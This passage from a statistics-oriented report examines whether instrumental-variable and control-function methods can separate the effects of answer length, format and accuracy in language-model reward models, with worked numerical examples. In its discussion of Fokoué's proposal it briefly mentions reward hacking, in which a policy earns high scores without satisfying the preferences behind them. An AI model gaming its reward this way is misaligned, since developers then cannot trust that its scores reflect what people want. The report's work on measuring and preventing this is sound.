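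Feldman and colleagues tried to control for the rest of the text with an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text. They found that this controls for too much, because the embedding also encodes the feature under study and so predicts almost perfectly which texts have a lot of it. As a result, no comparable texts have different amounts of the feature, which is a failure of overlap.

They measured the resulting bias with simulated outcomes. They generated 607,500 steered replies from 300 texts in each of three datasets, using 25 steering strengths for each feature. They then compared replies in the top and bottom fifths of each feature's measured intensity, with the feature's true average effect set at 5. The table gives the average size of the error for features that responded reasonably well to steering.

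| Model that wrote the replies | Controlling for the full embedding | After removing what the feature predicts | After dropping the main direction of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

The naive estimates were wrong by about 80% of the true effect. Both corrections remove information about the feature from the embedding before using it as a control, and they reduced the error to between a fifth and a third of the true effect. The error would probably be larger with human raters, because Feldman and colleagues built the simulated outcomes from embeddings they had already cleaned in this way. The first correction also failed for some features that steering hardly affected. In Qwen's replies, its average error for such features was 379.

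Feldman and colleagues also prove that the remaining bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the other features still differ between the two groups after the controls, and L measures how strongly the outcome responds to those differences. If steering changed only its target, δ would be zero and comparing the groups' averages would be enough. With human raters, L is unknown, and δ depends on features that the embedding may not capture.

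Rewriting finished answers has similar side effects, such as unintended edits to grammar and tone. A developer could borrow the double rewrite from *RATE* and show raters two rewritten versions of an answer, one long and one short. Quirks common to all rewritten text would then appear in both versions and cancel, but the extra content in the longer version would not.

### Random templates and Fokoué's proposal

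*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, by the statistician Ernest Fokoué, proposes a specific instrument for reward models. It is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without satisfying the preferences behind them. Fokoué represents the problem with a causal graph:

D → X → Ŷ ← U → Y.

D is the response, X its surface features, Ŷ the reward model's score, U the unobserved aspects of preference, and Y the true preference. A policy can maximise Ŷ by changing X, which does not affect Y.

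The proposed remedy is an instrument Z that changes the response and affects Y only through the response's true quality. Fokoué's example is a set of randomly assigned response templates that "constrain format independently of content". The effect of quality on preference is then supposed to be

Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, D),

the same ratio that recovered the effect of length in this report's first worked example.

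The graph does not support this use of the ratio. It has no arrow from D to Y, and the only path between them has arrows pointing into Ŷ from both sides, so it creates no correlation between D and Y. In the graph as drawn, the response has no effect on the true preference, and a valid instrument would give a ratio of zero. Adding an arrow from D to Y would solve this, but an ordinary regression would then be unbiased without an instrument, because no variable in the graph affects both D and Y. The argument also needs an arrow from U to D, which would be realistic on a chat service, where a user's purpose influences the prompt and so the response.

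Even with both arrows added, the developer has no data on Y. A preference dataset contains choices, which have to stand in for Y in the ratio. Because format affects choices directly, a template that changes format then violates exclusion.

The template also does little to change quality, since its purpose is to leave the content alone. Suppose that one unit of quality raises the probability that a rater picks a response by 0.3, and that a bulleted template raises it by 0.1 whatever the quality. If the template also changes quality by κ, then

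Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, D) = (0.3κ + 0.1) / κ = 0.3 + 0.1/κ.

With κ = 0.05, the ratio is 2.3, nearly eight times the true effect. If the template makes answers slightly worse, with κ = −0.05, the ratio is −1.7, which would mean that raters dislike quality. If the template works exactly as intended and changes only the format, κ is zero and the ratio is undefined. A template is therefore a worse instrument for quality when it separates format from content more cleanly.

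The same template is well suited to measuring the effect of format. A developer could randomly assign answers to appear as lists or paragraphs, keep the content identical, and compare how often raters choose each format. Because the developer sets the format directly, this experiment needs no instrument. Anyone who has decided that format should not count could then subtract its estimated effect from the reward. This would correct the reward for format but would not measure how much raters value quality.

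Fokoué simulates reward hacking but reports no experiment with templates or raters. In the simulation, a hidden engagement variable affects both the quality of the content and its length, while preference depends only on quality. A regression on length and a noisy measure of quality wrongly gives length a weight of about 0.53. The simulation contains no instrument, and the remedy it tests is double machine learning, which uses flexible models to adjust for measured variables. Fokoué recommends this method as an efficient way to apply the instrumental approach when there are many variables. However, the version in the paper assumes that the analyst has measured every confounder, so it cannot replace an instrument when the confounder is an unobserved rater factor.

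### Sampling seeds and model versions

Language models sample each word partly at random, and a number called the seed determines the random draws. The seed has nothing to do with the rater, but it fails the relevance condition for an instrument because it doesn't predict any particular feature of the answer, such as length. Seed 17 may produce a long answer to one prompt and a short answer to the next, and over many prompts its answers are about as long on average as those from seed 18.

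An analyst could instead treat every combination of prompt and seeds as a separate category. Each category would contain a single pair of answers, so the categories would predict the gap in length perfectly. Two-stage least squares would then return the ordinary least-squares estimate, because each predicted gap would equal the actual one. The randomness of the seed still helps keep the responses independent of the rater, but the gap in length already reflects that randomness.

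Model version is relevant as an instrument because one version often writes longer answers than another. Independence requires the developer to assign users to versions at random, because the users, the guidelines and the model otherwise all change over time. *Many Experiments, Few Repetitions, Unpaired Data, and Sparse Effects* (Schur, Pfister and colleagues, 2026) explains, for experiments in biology, that when the instrument is a set of categories, two-stage least squares amounts to averaging the feature and the outcome within each category, then fitting a line through the averages. Here, each model version would be a category.

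Suppose raters compare each version's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The old version writes answers as long as the baseline's and wins 50% of the time. The new one writes 100 words more and wins 60%. The slope of the line through these two points gives an estimated length effect of 10 percentage points per 100 words, even if the new version wins more often only because it makes fewer mistakes. More versions would help if their other qualities were unrelated to length, since the errors would tend to average out. But developers change many things between versions, and if versions with longer answers also tend to be better in other ways, adding more versions won't remove the bias.

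### Screen position and rating guidelines

A developer can easily randomise which response appears on the left, but this does not change the response's length, accuracy or any other feature. Any effect of position on the choice is therefore direct, whereas an instrument should affect the choice only through the feature being studied. Comparing the two orders measures only the size of the position effect.

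Changes in rating guidelines fail as instruments for the same reasons. If the developer tells a random half of the raters to ignore length, their choices may change, but the responses will not. In Han's notation, Y(d, z) differs from Y(d) by design. If the new guidelines apply to everyone from a certain date, independence can fail too, as it would have for Meta's emoji guidelines, which changed together with the data mix. A randomised change of guidelines still shows how much the weight raters put on length depends on the developer's instructions.

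### Raters of differing leniency

Some of economists' most productive instruments come from differences between the people who make official decisions. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, count at least 136 studies of this kind. Their paper begins with a 1932 report on New Jersey judges who were randomly assigned convicted defendants. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of their defendants, and the most lenient imprisoned 33.6%.

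Suppose a researcher wants to know how prison affects later employment. Comparing people who went to prison with people who did not would be misleading, because judges tend to imprison those who have committed worse crimes and may have had poorer prospects anyway. But chance decided which judge each defendant faced. If 40% of the severe judge's defendants had a job five years later and 46% of the lenient judge's did (invented figures), the estimated effect of prison is

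(40 − 46) / (57.7 − 33.6) ≈ −0.25,

a fall of 25 percentage points in the probability of having a job.

The design needs exclusion, which means the judge must affect employment only through the prison sentence. Chyn and colleagues note that exclusion would fail in a study of pre-trial detention if the same judges also decide who gets a court-appointed lawyer. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, give a similar example from patent offices, where exclusion would fail if some examiners also advised the firms. When effects differ between people, the standard version of the design also needs monotonicity: a stricter judge must imprison anyone a more lenient judge would.

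*Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2023) develops a joint test of exclusion and monotonicity and applies it to pre-trial detention in New York. It also proposes weaker versions of both conditions under which the estimate is still a weighted average of people's individual effects, with no negative weights. Random assignment of judges does not guarantee exclusion or monotonicity, so this work matters to anyone who wants to borrow the design.

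Raters differ in leniency too. Chyn and colleagues mention an early experiment in which more than a hundred mathematics teachers marked the same exam and gave it scores from 28 to 92. But randomly assigning raters does not provide an instrument for the features of a response, because a rater's leniency affects only the label. A severe rater does not make the response shorter or less accurate. In studies of judge leniency, the judge's decision is the treatment and the researcher studies what happens afterwards, whereas in preference data the rater's decision is the outcome.

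A forced choice between two responses also leaves little room for leniency. In Chyn and colleagues' model, a judge estimates the probability that a defendant will misbehave and orders detention if it exceeds a personal threshold. A rater who must pick one of two responses applies no such threshold. Generous and severe raters both accept exactly one response per pair, so a rater's general generosity doesn't affect which one they pick.

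An analyst could calculate how often each rater picks the longer response, which in the earlier example was 80% for specialists and 45% for laypeople. But these rates differ because of the raters' taste for length, which is the unobserved factor that an instrument is supposed to be independent of. Monotonicity would also be doubtful, because a rater who usually prefers long answers may reject one that contains a mistake, while a colleague with less taste for length may miss the mistake and choose it.

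A leniency design would work better where one person's decision changes what another person sees. For example, a service could randomly assign editors who either approve a draft answer or send it back for more detail, and customers could then compare the result with another answer. Strict editors would make the answers longer for reasons unrelated to the customers' tastes. Exclusion would require that editors change nothing else about the answers, which is hard to believe, as it is for brevity instructions.

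### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Relevance | Independence | Exclusion | What it could identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be brief" for one response, picked at random | Strong in large models, weaker in small ones | Holds | Fails for length alone | The effect of everything the instruction changes |
| Random response template | Strong for format, weak for quality | Holds | Fails for quality, plausible for format if the content is identical | The effect of format |
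| Sampling seed | None for any particular feature | Holds | Fails for any single feature | Nothing that the gap does not already show |
| Model version | Often strong | Holds only with random assignment | Fails for any single feature | The effect of switching versions |
| Raters of differing leniency | None | Holds only with random assignment | Fails | How raters differ |
| Screen position | None | Holds with random order | Fails | The effect of position |
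| Change in rating guidelines | None | Holds only with random assignment | Fails | The effect of the guidelines on choices |

Only the candidates that act on the text are relevant to its features, and none of them gives a clean estimate for length or accuracy alone. Correcting for this by including every feature that the instruction changes requires more instruments.

### Why the number of instruments matters

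Suppose that a brevity instruction shortens an answer by one unit and also lowers its accuracy by half a unit. Raters value a unit of length at 0.2 and a unit of accuracy at 0.4, so the answer loses

0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4

in utility. The developer can estimate this total but cannot divide it between the two features. A value of 0.4 for length and nothing for accuracy fits the data equally well, as does nothing for length and 0.8 for accuracy.

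A second instruction, such as "check every fact", can determine both values. If it raises accuracy by one unit and length by half a unit, the answer gains 0.5, and only the true values of 0.2 for length and 0.4 for accuracy fit both results. The second instruction must change the features in different proportions from the first. Another request for brevity that also reduced length and accuracy in a ratio of two to one would add no information. In general, a linear model needs at least as many instruments as endogenous features, and the instruments' effects on those features must be linearly independent. Other features don't need a separate instrument, because a feature unrelated to the unobserved factors can serve as its own.

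In *Sequential Underspecified Instrument Selection for Cause-Effect Estimation*, Ailer, Hartford and Kilbertus (2023) show what an analyst can still learn with too few instruments. Their motivating examples come from biology, such as using a handful of antibiotics to study the effects of thousands of species of gut bacteria. They prove that the analyst can recover the projection of the true effects onto the "instrumented subspace", the directions in which the instruments move the features. With the brevity instruction alone, this projection gives 0.32 for length and 0.16 for accuracy. Both values are wrong, but together they correctly predict the loss of 0.4 from any change that reduces length and accuracy in the same proportions as the instruction did.

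For a reward model that reads a whole text, the counting requirement and exclusion are hard to satisfy together. If raters cannot see the instruction, they can react to it only through the text, so exclusion holds almost automatically when the developer treats every feature of the text as endogenous. But the internal vector of LLaMA 7B has 4,096 entries, so even a reward that is linear in those entries could need 4,096 instructions with linearly independent effects. If the developer includes only length, a single instruction satisfies the counting requirement, but exclusion fails because the instruction also changes the omitted features.

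Writing thousands of instructions is at least feasible, since a new instruction costs far less than a new antibiotic. Ailer and colleagues show that an analyst can run separate experiments with different instruments and combine the results into the estimate that a single experiment with all of them would have given. They also provide an algorithm that picks the most informative instruments for each round. A developer could use these methods to cover the directions in which the policy is most likely to move. During training, the policy can still move in other directions, where the instruments would not support the estimated reward.

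Schur and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, an analyst can identify the effects of more features than there are instruments if only a few of those effects are nonzero. For preference data, this means assuming that most features do not matter to raters. That assumption is easier to defend for a list of recognisable features, such as length, tone and number of citations, than for the entries of a language model's internal vector, because a property like length can be spread over many entries. All of these results assume that effects are linear and the same for everyone. Chyn and colleagues warn that when judges' decisions affect people in several ways and those effects vary between people, the usual estimates are hard to interpret unless the decisions meet strict conditions.

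Using many instruments also leaves few labels for each one. A dataset of 40,000 comparisons would give each of 4,096 instructions about ten labels. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe a bias that arises in judge designs with many examiners who each have modest influence. The analyst estimates each examiner's leniency from the same cases whose outcomes are under study, so the instrument picks up some of each case's unobserved factors, and the two-stage least squares estimate moves towards the biased least-squares estimate. A reward model with thousands of random instructions would face the same problem, even if every instruction were valid.

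## Estimating a reward model with an instrument

None of the candidates in the previous section was a clean instrument for length alone. If a developer did find an instruction that changed the length of an answer and nothing else that raters notice, they would still have to use it in a model of choices, where the instrumental-variable methods for linear regression must be modified.

Take a chat service that shows each user two answers, A from a personalised system and B from a standard one. The personalised system remembers what the user is working on. When it remembers a lot, it writes more, and its answer also suits the user better. The reward model cannot see the memory, so it credits length with the better fit. For each pair, the service also draws a random number z and tells the personalised system to lengthen or shorten its answer by that amount. In numbers,

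d = z + v
the user picks A if 0.5d + e > 0,

where d is the gap in length, v is the part of the gap that comes from the memory, and e is everything else that affects the choice. All three of z, v and e are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The instruction is independent of v and e, but v and e have a correlation of 0.6.

If A were one unit longer than B for everybody, Φ(0.5), or 69%, would choose A. An ordinary probit model of the choice on the length gap has a slope of 0.88 and predicts 81%.

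### Why plugging in the predicted gap fails

Two-stage least squares replaces the endogenous feature with its prediction from the instrument. The obvious imitation is to regress d on z and then fit a probit or logistic model to the predicted gap, which here is just z. Substituting z + v for d, the user picks A if

0.5z + (0.5v + e) > 0.

The bracket is independent of z, but its variance is 0.25 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.85. The fitted slope is therefore 0.5/√1.85 = 0.37, which predicts that 64% would choose the longer answer. This is the attenuation described earlier, but here the analyst caused it by moving part of the gap into the noise.

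The logistic model behaves similarly. Vansteelandt, Bowden and colleagues (2011), in *On Instrumental Variables Estimation of Causal Odds Ratios*, derive an approximation in which the slope shrinks by the factor

1/√(1 + 0.35β²s²).

Here s² is the variance of the gap that the instrument leaves unexplained, and β is the slope on the gap in an ordinary logistic regression that also includes the instrument. With β = 1 and s² = 4, the estimate shrinks by about a third, however large the sample. *Two-stage residual inclusion estimation* (Terza, Basu and Rathouz, 2008) shows that, for a broad class of parametric models, replacing the endogenous variable with its first-stage prediction gives inconsistent estimates, while keeping the variable and adding the first-stage residual gives consistent ones. *Causal Inference with Two-Stage Logistic Regression* gives closed-form expressions for the bias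 in the logistic case.

The shortcut can still be used to test whether length has any effect, because the plug-in estimate converges on zero if it has none. In a probit model that is linear in the features, the shortcut also shrinks every coefficient by the same factor, so the trade-offs between features don't change. Orihara and Goto (2025), in *Comparison of Instrumental Variable Methods With Continuous Exposure and Binary Outcome*, found that it did slightly better than adding the residual in some simulations of 100,000 people. In one with a true coefficient of 0.1, plugging in predictions gave 0.109 and adding the residual gave 0.142. Adding the residual changes the scale of the coefficient, for reasons given below, but that would only raise it to about 0.115. Both methods did badly when all the instruments were weak.

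Reward models are not linear in length, however. Imbens and Wooldridge (2008), in *Control Function and Related Methods*, warn that plugging predictions into a nonlinear function, such as a square, gives inconsistent estimates even of the coefficients' relative sizes. A more basic obstacle is that a reward model takes text as input, and no text corresponds to a predicted length.

### The control function for pairwise labels

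A control function leaves the actual responses in place and adds one number to the model. For pairwise labels the procedure is as follows.

1. Regress the gap d on the instrument z and on the gaps in any features that are not endogenous.
2. Keep the residual v̂, the part of each gap that this regression does not explain.
3. Fit the reward model to the actual responses with the residual as an extra term:
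   P(A preferred to B) = F(r_θ(A) − r_θ(B) + λv̂),
   where F is the logistic or the normal distribution function and training chooses λ together with θ.
4. Resample the data and repeat the first three steps many times to obtain standard errors.
5. Leave out λv̂ when scoring new responses, and average over it when predicting what share of raters will choose a response.

With the normal distribution this is the two-step estimator that Rivers and Vuong (1988) proposed in *Limited information estimators and exogeneity tests for simultaneous probit models*. It works because, among pairs with the same v, the gap differs only through the random instruction. In the chat service, e equals 0.6v plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, so

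P(A preferred to B) = Φ((0.5d + 0.6v)/0.8) = Φ(0.625d + 0.75v).

The positive coefficient on v picks up the users whose answers were long because the system knew them well.

#### What the first stage assumes

Two-stage least squares still gives a consistent estimate in a linear model if the analyst fits a straight line to a curved relation between z and d. But the control function requires a correct first-stage equation and a v that is independent of z, not just uncorrelated with it, because v̂ has to capture everything that connects the gap to the unobserved causes of the choice. An instruction to "be brief" removes more words from long answers, so the developer should at least let the instruction's effect vary with the prompt in the first stage.

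If the labels A and B in each pair are arbitrary, swapping them changes the sign of d, so z and v̂ must change sign too. The developer can code z as 1 when A received the instruction and −1 when B did, and run the regression without an intercept.

The gap must also be continuous. For a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a list, the gap can only be −1, 0 or 1. The residual then has only three possible values for each value of z, and those values change with z, so it cannot be independent of z. Imbens and Wooldridge knew of no two-step method for a probit model with a discrete endogenous feature. Their alternatives are to model the feature and the choice jointly by maximum likelihood, or to fall back on a linear model of the choice probability and two-stage least squares.

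#### What the choice model assumes

Adding λv̂ assumes that the unobserved part of utility rises in proportion to v, and that the remaining noise is independent of the responses and has the distribution F. Both assumptions hold when the errors are normal, which is why econometricians usually present the method with a probit model. The Bradley-Terry model needs logistic noise, and the sum of a normal and a logistic variable is neither normal nor logistic. *A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models* (Petrin and Train, 2009) therefore splits the unobserved utility into a normal part, which may be correlated with the residual, and an independent part that gives the logistic curve. The choice probability is then a logistic curve averaged over random draws of the normal part that the residual does not explain.

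A developer can loosen these assumptions by adding powers of v̂, though only odd powers change sign when the responses swap places. Blundell and Powell's 2004 estimator loosens them further. According to Vansteelandt and colleagues, it replaces the assumed curves with kernel regressions, which average the outcomes of similar observations. It no longer gives an easily interpreted coefficient, but it can still give the share of people who would choose an option. It also still needs a continuous feature.

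Text creates a further problem that economists do not have. The reward model can measure length from the answer, but estimating λ requires that it cannot also infer z. If the wording reveals which instruction the system received, a flexible reward model can infer z, reconstruct v̂ and absorb its effect into the score. The data then no longer determine how to divide that effect between r_θ and λ.

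#### An application to cable television

Petrin and Train tested the method on the television choices of 11,810 American households in 172 markets. Cable companies with better programming charge more, but the data did not record programming quality. Without a correction, the price coefficient was −0.02 for the lowest income group and positive for three of the five groups, as if higher prices attracted customers. Petrin and Train regressed price on the attributes of each package and on the prices that the same company charged elsewhere, then added the residuals to the choice model. The price coefficient for the lowest income group became −0.10, and the coefficients for all five groups were now negative. The residuals had positive coefficients, as expected if unexplained high prices reflect unrecorded quality.

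How well a control function corrects for endogeneity depends on the instrument. Prices in other markets are a debatable instrument, because a national advertising campaign could raise demand and prices in every market at once. When Petrin and Train used each market's average demographics instead, the estimated price coefficient rose, which is consistent with that worry.

#### Standard errors

The residual is an estimate, and standard errors from the final model alone leave out its uncertainty. Bootstrapping both stages together corrects this, and Petrin and Train report that an analytical formula gave very similar results. If raters judged several pairs, the developer should resample raters rather than individual judgments. Refitting a language model hundreds of times takes a lot of compute. The developer could instead freeze the model's internal features and refit only the last layer, but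 the standard errors would then leave out uncertainty about the features.

Testing whether λ is zero is simpler. If the gap is not endogenous, first-stage uncertainty does not affect this test, so the ordinary standard error is valid in large samples.

#### Scoring new responses

New responses have no residual, and their scores should leave out λv̂ because it measures something about the users who happened to receive long answers. Dropping the term is enough to rank responses, but in the chat service it leaves a slope of 0.625 instead of the true 0.5. Coefficients are estimated relative to the unexplained noise, and the residual explains part of that noise, so all the coefficients come out larger. *A review of instrumental variable estimators for Mendelian randomization*, which covers studies that use genes as instruments, makes the same point about logistic models, where the estimate becomes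 conditional on the residuals.

To predict shares for a new pair, the developer has to compute F(r_θ(A) − r_θ(B) + λv̂) with the residual v̂ from every pair in the training data and take the mean. In the probit case, there is a formula: 0.625/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.5.

| Method | Slope on length | Predicted share choosing an answer one unit longer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probit | 0.88 | 81% |
| Predicted gap plugged in | 0.37 | 64% |
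| Control function, residual set to zero | 0.625 | 73% |
| Control function, residual averaged out | 0.50 | 69% |

The last two rows differ only in the overall scale of the reward, so a developer who trains the policy to a fixed divergence from the starting model gets the same policy from either.

### Skewed features

Word counts are usually skewed, because an answer cannot have fewer than zero words but can run to thousands. The gap in length between two answers may be skewed too, especially if they come from different systems. Simulations by Vansteelandt and colleagues suggest that skewness can matter more than the choice between plugging in and adding residuals (the control function). With a symmetric feature, strong confounding and a true effect of 1, plugging in gave an average estimate of 0.74, and only 27% of its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. The control function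 gave an average of 1.01, and 95% of its intervals contained the true effect. With a skewed feature and no true effect, plugging in correctly gave zero, but the control function gave −0.56.

They recommend the logistic structural mean model, an estimator that makes no assumptions about the feature's distribution. For pairs, the analyst first fits an ordinary logistic regression of the choice on the gap and the instruction. For a trial value ψ of the effect, the analyst then subtracts ψd from each rater's predicted log odds, which gives the probability that the rater would have chosen A if the answers had been equally long. Because the instruction was random, this probability should have the same average under each instruction, so the estimate is the ψ that makes the averages equal. In the skewed simulation, the estimate was −0.01.

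The structural mean model also works for features that a response either has or lacks, where the control function can fail badly. In a trial of home audio tapes for people trying to lower their cholesterol, some participants did not use the tapes. The structural mean model gave an odds ratio for success of 1.31 (95% interval 0.72 to 2.40), while the control function gave 0.02 (interval 0 to 10¹⁷¹). The structural mean model still assumes that the effect does not depend on the instruction among raters with the same gap. It also needs at least one equation for each unknown effect, so it is better suited to measuring the effect of one feature than to training an entire reward model.

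### Whose tastes the estimate represents

The instrument weights raters by the size of the gap it opens for them. In the chat service, the instruction changes every rater's gap by the same amount. In the earlier example, it opened a gap of 2 units for specialists, whose taste for length was 0.15, and 1 unit for laypeople, whose taste was −0.05, so the estimate was 0.083 instead of the average taste of 0.05.

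The size of the error follows from a short derivation. Let z be 1 if the instruction lengthens A and −1 if it lengthens B. Write π for the gap that it opens for a given rater and c for the rater's taste, so that d = πz and the rater chooses A with probability 0.5 + cπz. Then Cov(z, choice) is the average of cπ, Cov(z, d) is the average of π, and

E[cπ] / E[π] = E[c] + Cov(c, π) / E[π].

The last term is the error, which in the example is 0.05/1.5, or about 0.033. Specialists get two thirds of the weight and laypeople one third. If the instruction shortened some raters' answers instead of lengthening them, those raters would have negative weights. The textbook chapter *Instrumental Variables* notes that an analyst usually cannot inspect such weights, because nobody observes how each person would have responded to another value of the instrument.

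The control function has the same problem in a Bradley-Terry model. The two groups' slopes in log odds are 0.69 and −0.20, which average 0.25, but the control function gives (2 × 0.69 − 0.20)/3, or about 0.40. Its first stage predicts a gap of 1.5 for both groups, so the residuals are 0.5z for specialists and −0.5z for laypeople. These residuals depend on the instruction, which violates the independence assumption.

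In the linear case, Imbens and Wooldridge give a sufficient condition for the instrument to recover the average taste, namely that the covariance between taste and the gap is the same at every value of the instrument. The condition fails here because the covariance is 0.05 when z is 1 and −0.05 when z is −1. If the instruction had created the same gap for everyone, the covariance would have been zero at both values of z.

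Whether the weighting is a mistake depends on the target quantity. If a developer plans to send the same instruction to every user, the average of cπ, 0.125, is the correct effect on the probability of choosing the lengthened answer, because specialists' answers will grow twice as much. The weighting is wrong if the developer wants a reward for length that represents all users equally.

Such a developer can let taste vary with the residual. Imbens and Wooldridge describe a procedure from 1984 that adds the product of the residual and the feature to a linear regression. For pairs, the product has to be d × (zv̂), because dv̂ would not change sign when the responses swap places. In the example, zv̂ is 0.5 for specialists and −0.5 for laypeople, so it reveals who is who, and the regression becomes

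P(A preferred to B) = 0.5 + 0.05d + 0.2d(zv̂).

The coefficient on d is now the average taste, assuming each rater's taste multiplies the gap. But only specialists see gaps of 2 units, so the same data could come from a single population that dislikes small increases in length and likes large ones. Giving the instruction at two strengths would distinguish these explanations. At double strength, laypeople would also see 2-unit gaps. If tastes differ, 40% of them would choose the longer answer, compared with 80% of specialists at the same gap.

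A developer can also measure π directly, which economists rarely can, by generating the answer under both instructions for the same user, showing only one, and recording the difference. Random sampling adds some error, which the service can reduce by generating each version several times. Dividing each rater's response to the instruction by π gives 0.15 for specialists and −0.05 for laypeople, with an unweighted average of 0.05. Raters whose answers barely change would make this average very noisy, and those whose answers never change contribute no information about their taste.

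Differences in taste also complicate economists' demand models. Gandhi, Kim and Petrin study the case in which the endogenous variable interacts with the unobserved part of utility in *Identification and Estimation in Discrete Choice Demand Models*. Standard instrumental methods fail in this case, so they combine the usual instruments with a generalised control function. Using a well-known dataset on car purchases, they rejected the assumption of no interaction and found that buyers were significantly more sensitive to price when the model allowed for the interaction.

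### Recovering utilities from market shares

Those car data come from a 1995 paper by Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes. According to Petrin and Train, the paper's method is the most widely used correction for endogeneity in demand models. It infers utilities from market shares, a step known as inversion, and then handles endogeneity in an ordinary linear regression.

The simplest version for preference data needs many raters to judge the same pair. If a share s of them choose A, then

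δ = log(s/(1 − s))

is the difference in utility between A and B for that group. It includes ξ, everything the group has in common that the analyst cannot see, such as specialists' liking for a technical style. The analyst can now write δ = b·d + ξ and estimate b by two-stage least squares, with each pair as one observation. The logistic curve no longer causes trouble because the inversion has already removed it. When tastes differ within the group, no formula gives δ. A computer has to adjust the values of δ until the predicted shares match the observed ones, and repeat this for every trial value of the other parameters.

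The method needs accurate shares because the logarithm magnifies sampling error. If the true share is 70%, δ is 0.85, and the standard error of its estimate is about 0.22 with 100 raters and 0.69 with 10. With three raters, there is a 37% chance that all agree, which makes the estimated δ infinite. With one rater, it is always infinite. Petrin and Train had an average of 69 households in each market, and their estimate for the lowest income group was −0.092 by inversion and −0.100 by the control function. Both estimates use the same instruments, so their agreement supports the modelling but is little evidence of whether the instruments are valid.

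Most preference datasets have between one and five labels per pair. In the chat service, users may all see different pairs, so there are no shares to invert. Public leaderboards come closest to markets, since thousands of visitors vote on the same two language models. A developer could use those shares to study how a model's average response length affects its win rate, but each model would be one observation, and the responses behind each vote would differ. Pooling labels across pairs would hide the differences between responses that a reward model has to learn.

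### Flexible reward functions and Deep IV

The methods so far specify how length enters the choice, or how the unobserved factors do. Nonparametric instrumental variables leave the effect of length as an unknown function h. Let y be 1 if the rater chooses A and 0 otherwise, and suppose that y equals h(d) plus an error that averages zero at every value of the instrument. Taking averages at each z gives the conditional moment equation

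E[y | z] = ∫ h(x) f(x | z) dx,

where f(x | z) is the density of the gap among pairs with instruction z. The data reveal the left side and f, and the analyst has to solve for h.

A unique solution requires completeness, which means that if the average of a function g(d) is zero at every value of z, then g must be zero. If completeness fails, some nonzero g averages to zero at every z, and adding it to h fits the data equally well. A single instruction that the developer either sends or withholds gives only two equations, which cannot determine a whole curve. A numerical word target that varies continuously can determine the curve for length. An unrestricted function of the full text would require instructions that vary in as many ways as the text does, which is the most extreme form of the counting problem from the previous section.

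Even a unique solution can be unstable, because the integral smooths out the details of h. In the chat service d = z + v, and averaging over v shrinks a wave sin(kx) in h by the factor exp(−k²/2). At k = 1 about 61% of the wave remains in E[y | z], but at k = 3 only 1.1% does. Recovering h reverses this shrinkage, which magnifies errors in the measured choice rates 90-fold at k = 3 and almost 3,000-fold at k = 4, so small sampling errors produce large spurious ripples in the estimated reward. Avoiding these ripples requires favouring smooth functions, for example by building h from a few powers of d. This introduces some bias, and estimates improve slowly as the data grow.

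Deep IV, which Jason Hartford and colleagues introduced in 2017, solves the same equation with two neural networks. The first learns the distribution of the endogenous feature given the instrument and any observed context, and the second represents h. For each observation, the method draws several values of the feature from the first network, averages h over them, and trains the second network to bring this average close to the observed outcome. The squared error contains the square of an average, so an unbiased gradient requires two independent sets of draws. Deep IV limits the size of the network and the length of training instead of explicitly favoring smooth functions.

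For reward models, a developer can replace the first network with samples from the language model that wrote the responses, but only if the sampling includes everything that affected the original responses. If hidden memories of users shape the answers, the developer has to sample with those memories in their natural proportions. The responses are already independent of the rater given the prompt when no hidden information shapes them, so there is no confounding to correct in that case.

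A deeper difficulty is that the label is binary. A choice can only be 0 or 1, so it cannot equal a smooth function of length plus an error that does not change with length. In the chat service, the true share choosing A at gap x is Φ(0.5x), but the solution to the moment equation is approximately Φ(0.395x). Even with unlimited data, a perfectly fitted Deep IV model would still predict that 65% choose an answer one unit longer, when the truth is 69%. This is much closer than the 81% from an ordinary probit, and slightly closer than the result of plugging in the predicted gap.

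### Bounds when the developer assumes less

The control function gives the exact answer for the chat service because it models how the gap arises. Andrew Chesher showed in 2010 that if the analyst has a valid instrument but no such model, data on discrete outcomes generally narrow the effect to a range rather than a single value.

Suppose answer A is either long or short, a random instruction raises the share of long answers from 30% to 80%, and the labels come out as follows.

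| | A long, chosen | A long, rejected | A short, chosen | A short, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 62% | 18% | 4% | 16% |
| Without it | 27% | 3% | 29% | 41% |

In the first group, 62% of raters saw a long A and chose it, and another 20% saw a short A. If A were always long, between 62% and 82% of raters would choose A, depending on how many of that 20% would choose it. The same reasoning applied to the second group gives a range of 29% to 59% if A were always short. Making A long rather than short therefore raises the share of raters who choose it by between 3 and 53 percentage points.

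Chesher's model also assumes that a single unobserved factor, independent of the instruction, ranks raters by how readily they choose A, and that the ranking is the same whether A is long or short. In these data, that implies length can only help A. The share of raters who would choose a long A is therefore at least 66%, the share who chose A with the instruction, and the share who would choose a short A is at most 56%, the share who chose A without the instruction. Under this assumption, the effect lies between 10 and 53 percentage points.

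The ordinary instrumental ratio is (66 − 56)/(80 − 30), or 20 points. It lies inside the range of 10 to 53 points but describes only the raters whose answers the instruction lengthened, provided it shortened nobody's. Applying it to all raters requires an assumption about the others, and the bounds show how much the result depends on that assumption. From the range alone, a developer would know that length makes raters more likely to choose an answer, but not how much weight to give length relative to accuracy. More labels would not narrow the range, but a more effective instruction would. If A were long whenever the system received the instruction and short whenever it did not, the upper and lower bounds would be equal.

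## What instruments have achieved in related learning problems

Nobody appears to have trained a language model's reward model with any of these estimators. Searches of the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026 found no such experiment. The searches covered papers on instruments since June 2025 and papers on control functions from any date. They did not cover the wider web, so an experiment may exist elsewhere. The random response templates in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* remain a proposal.

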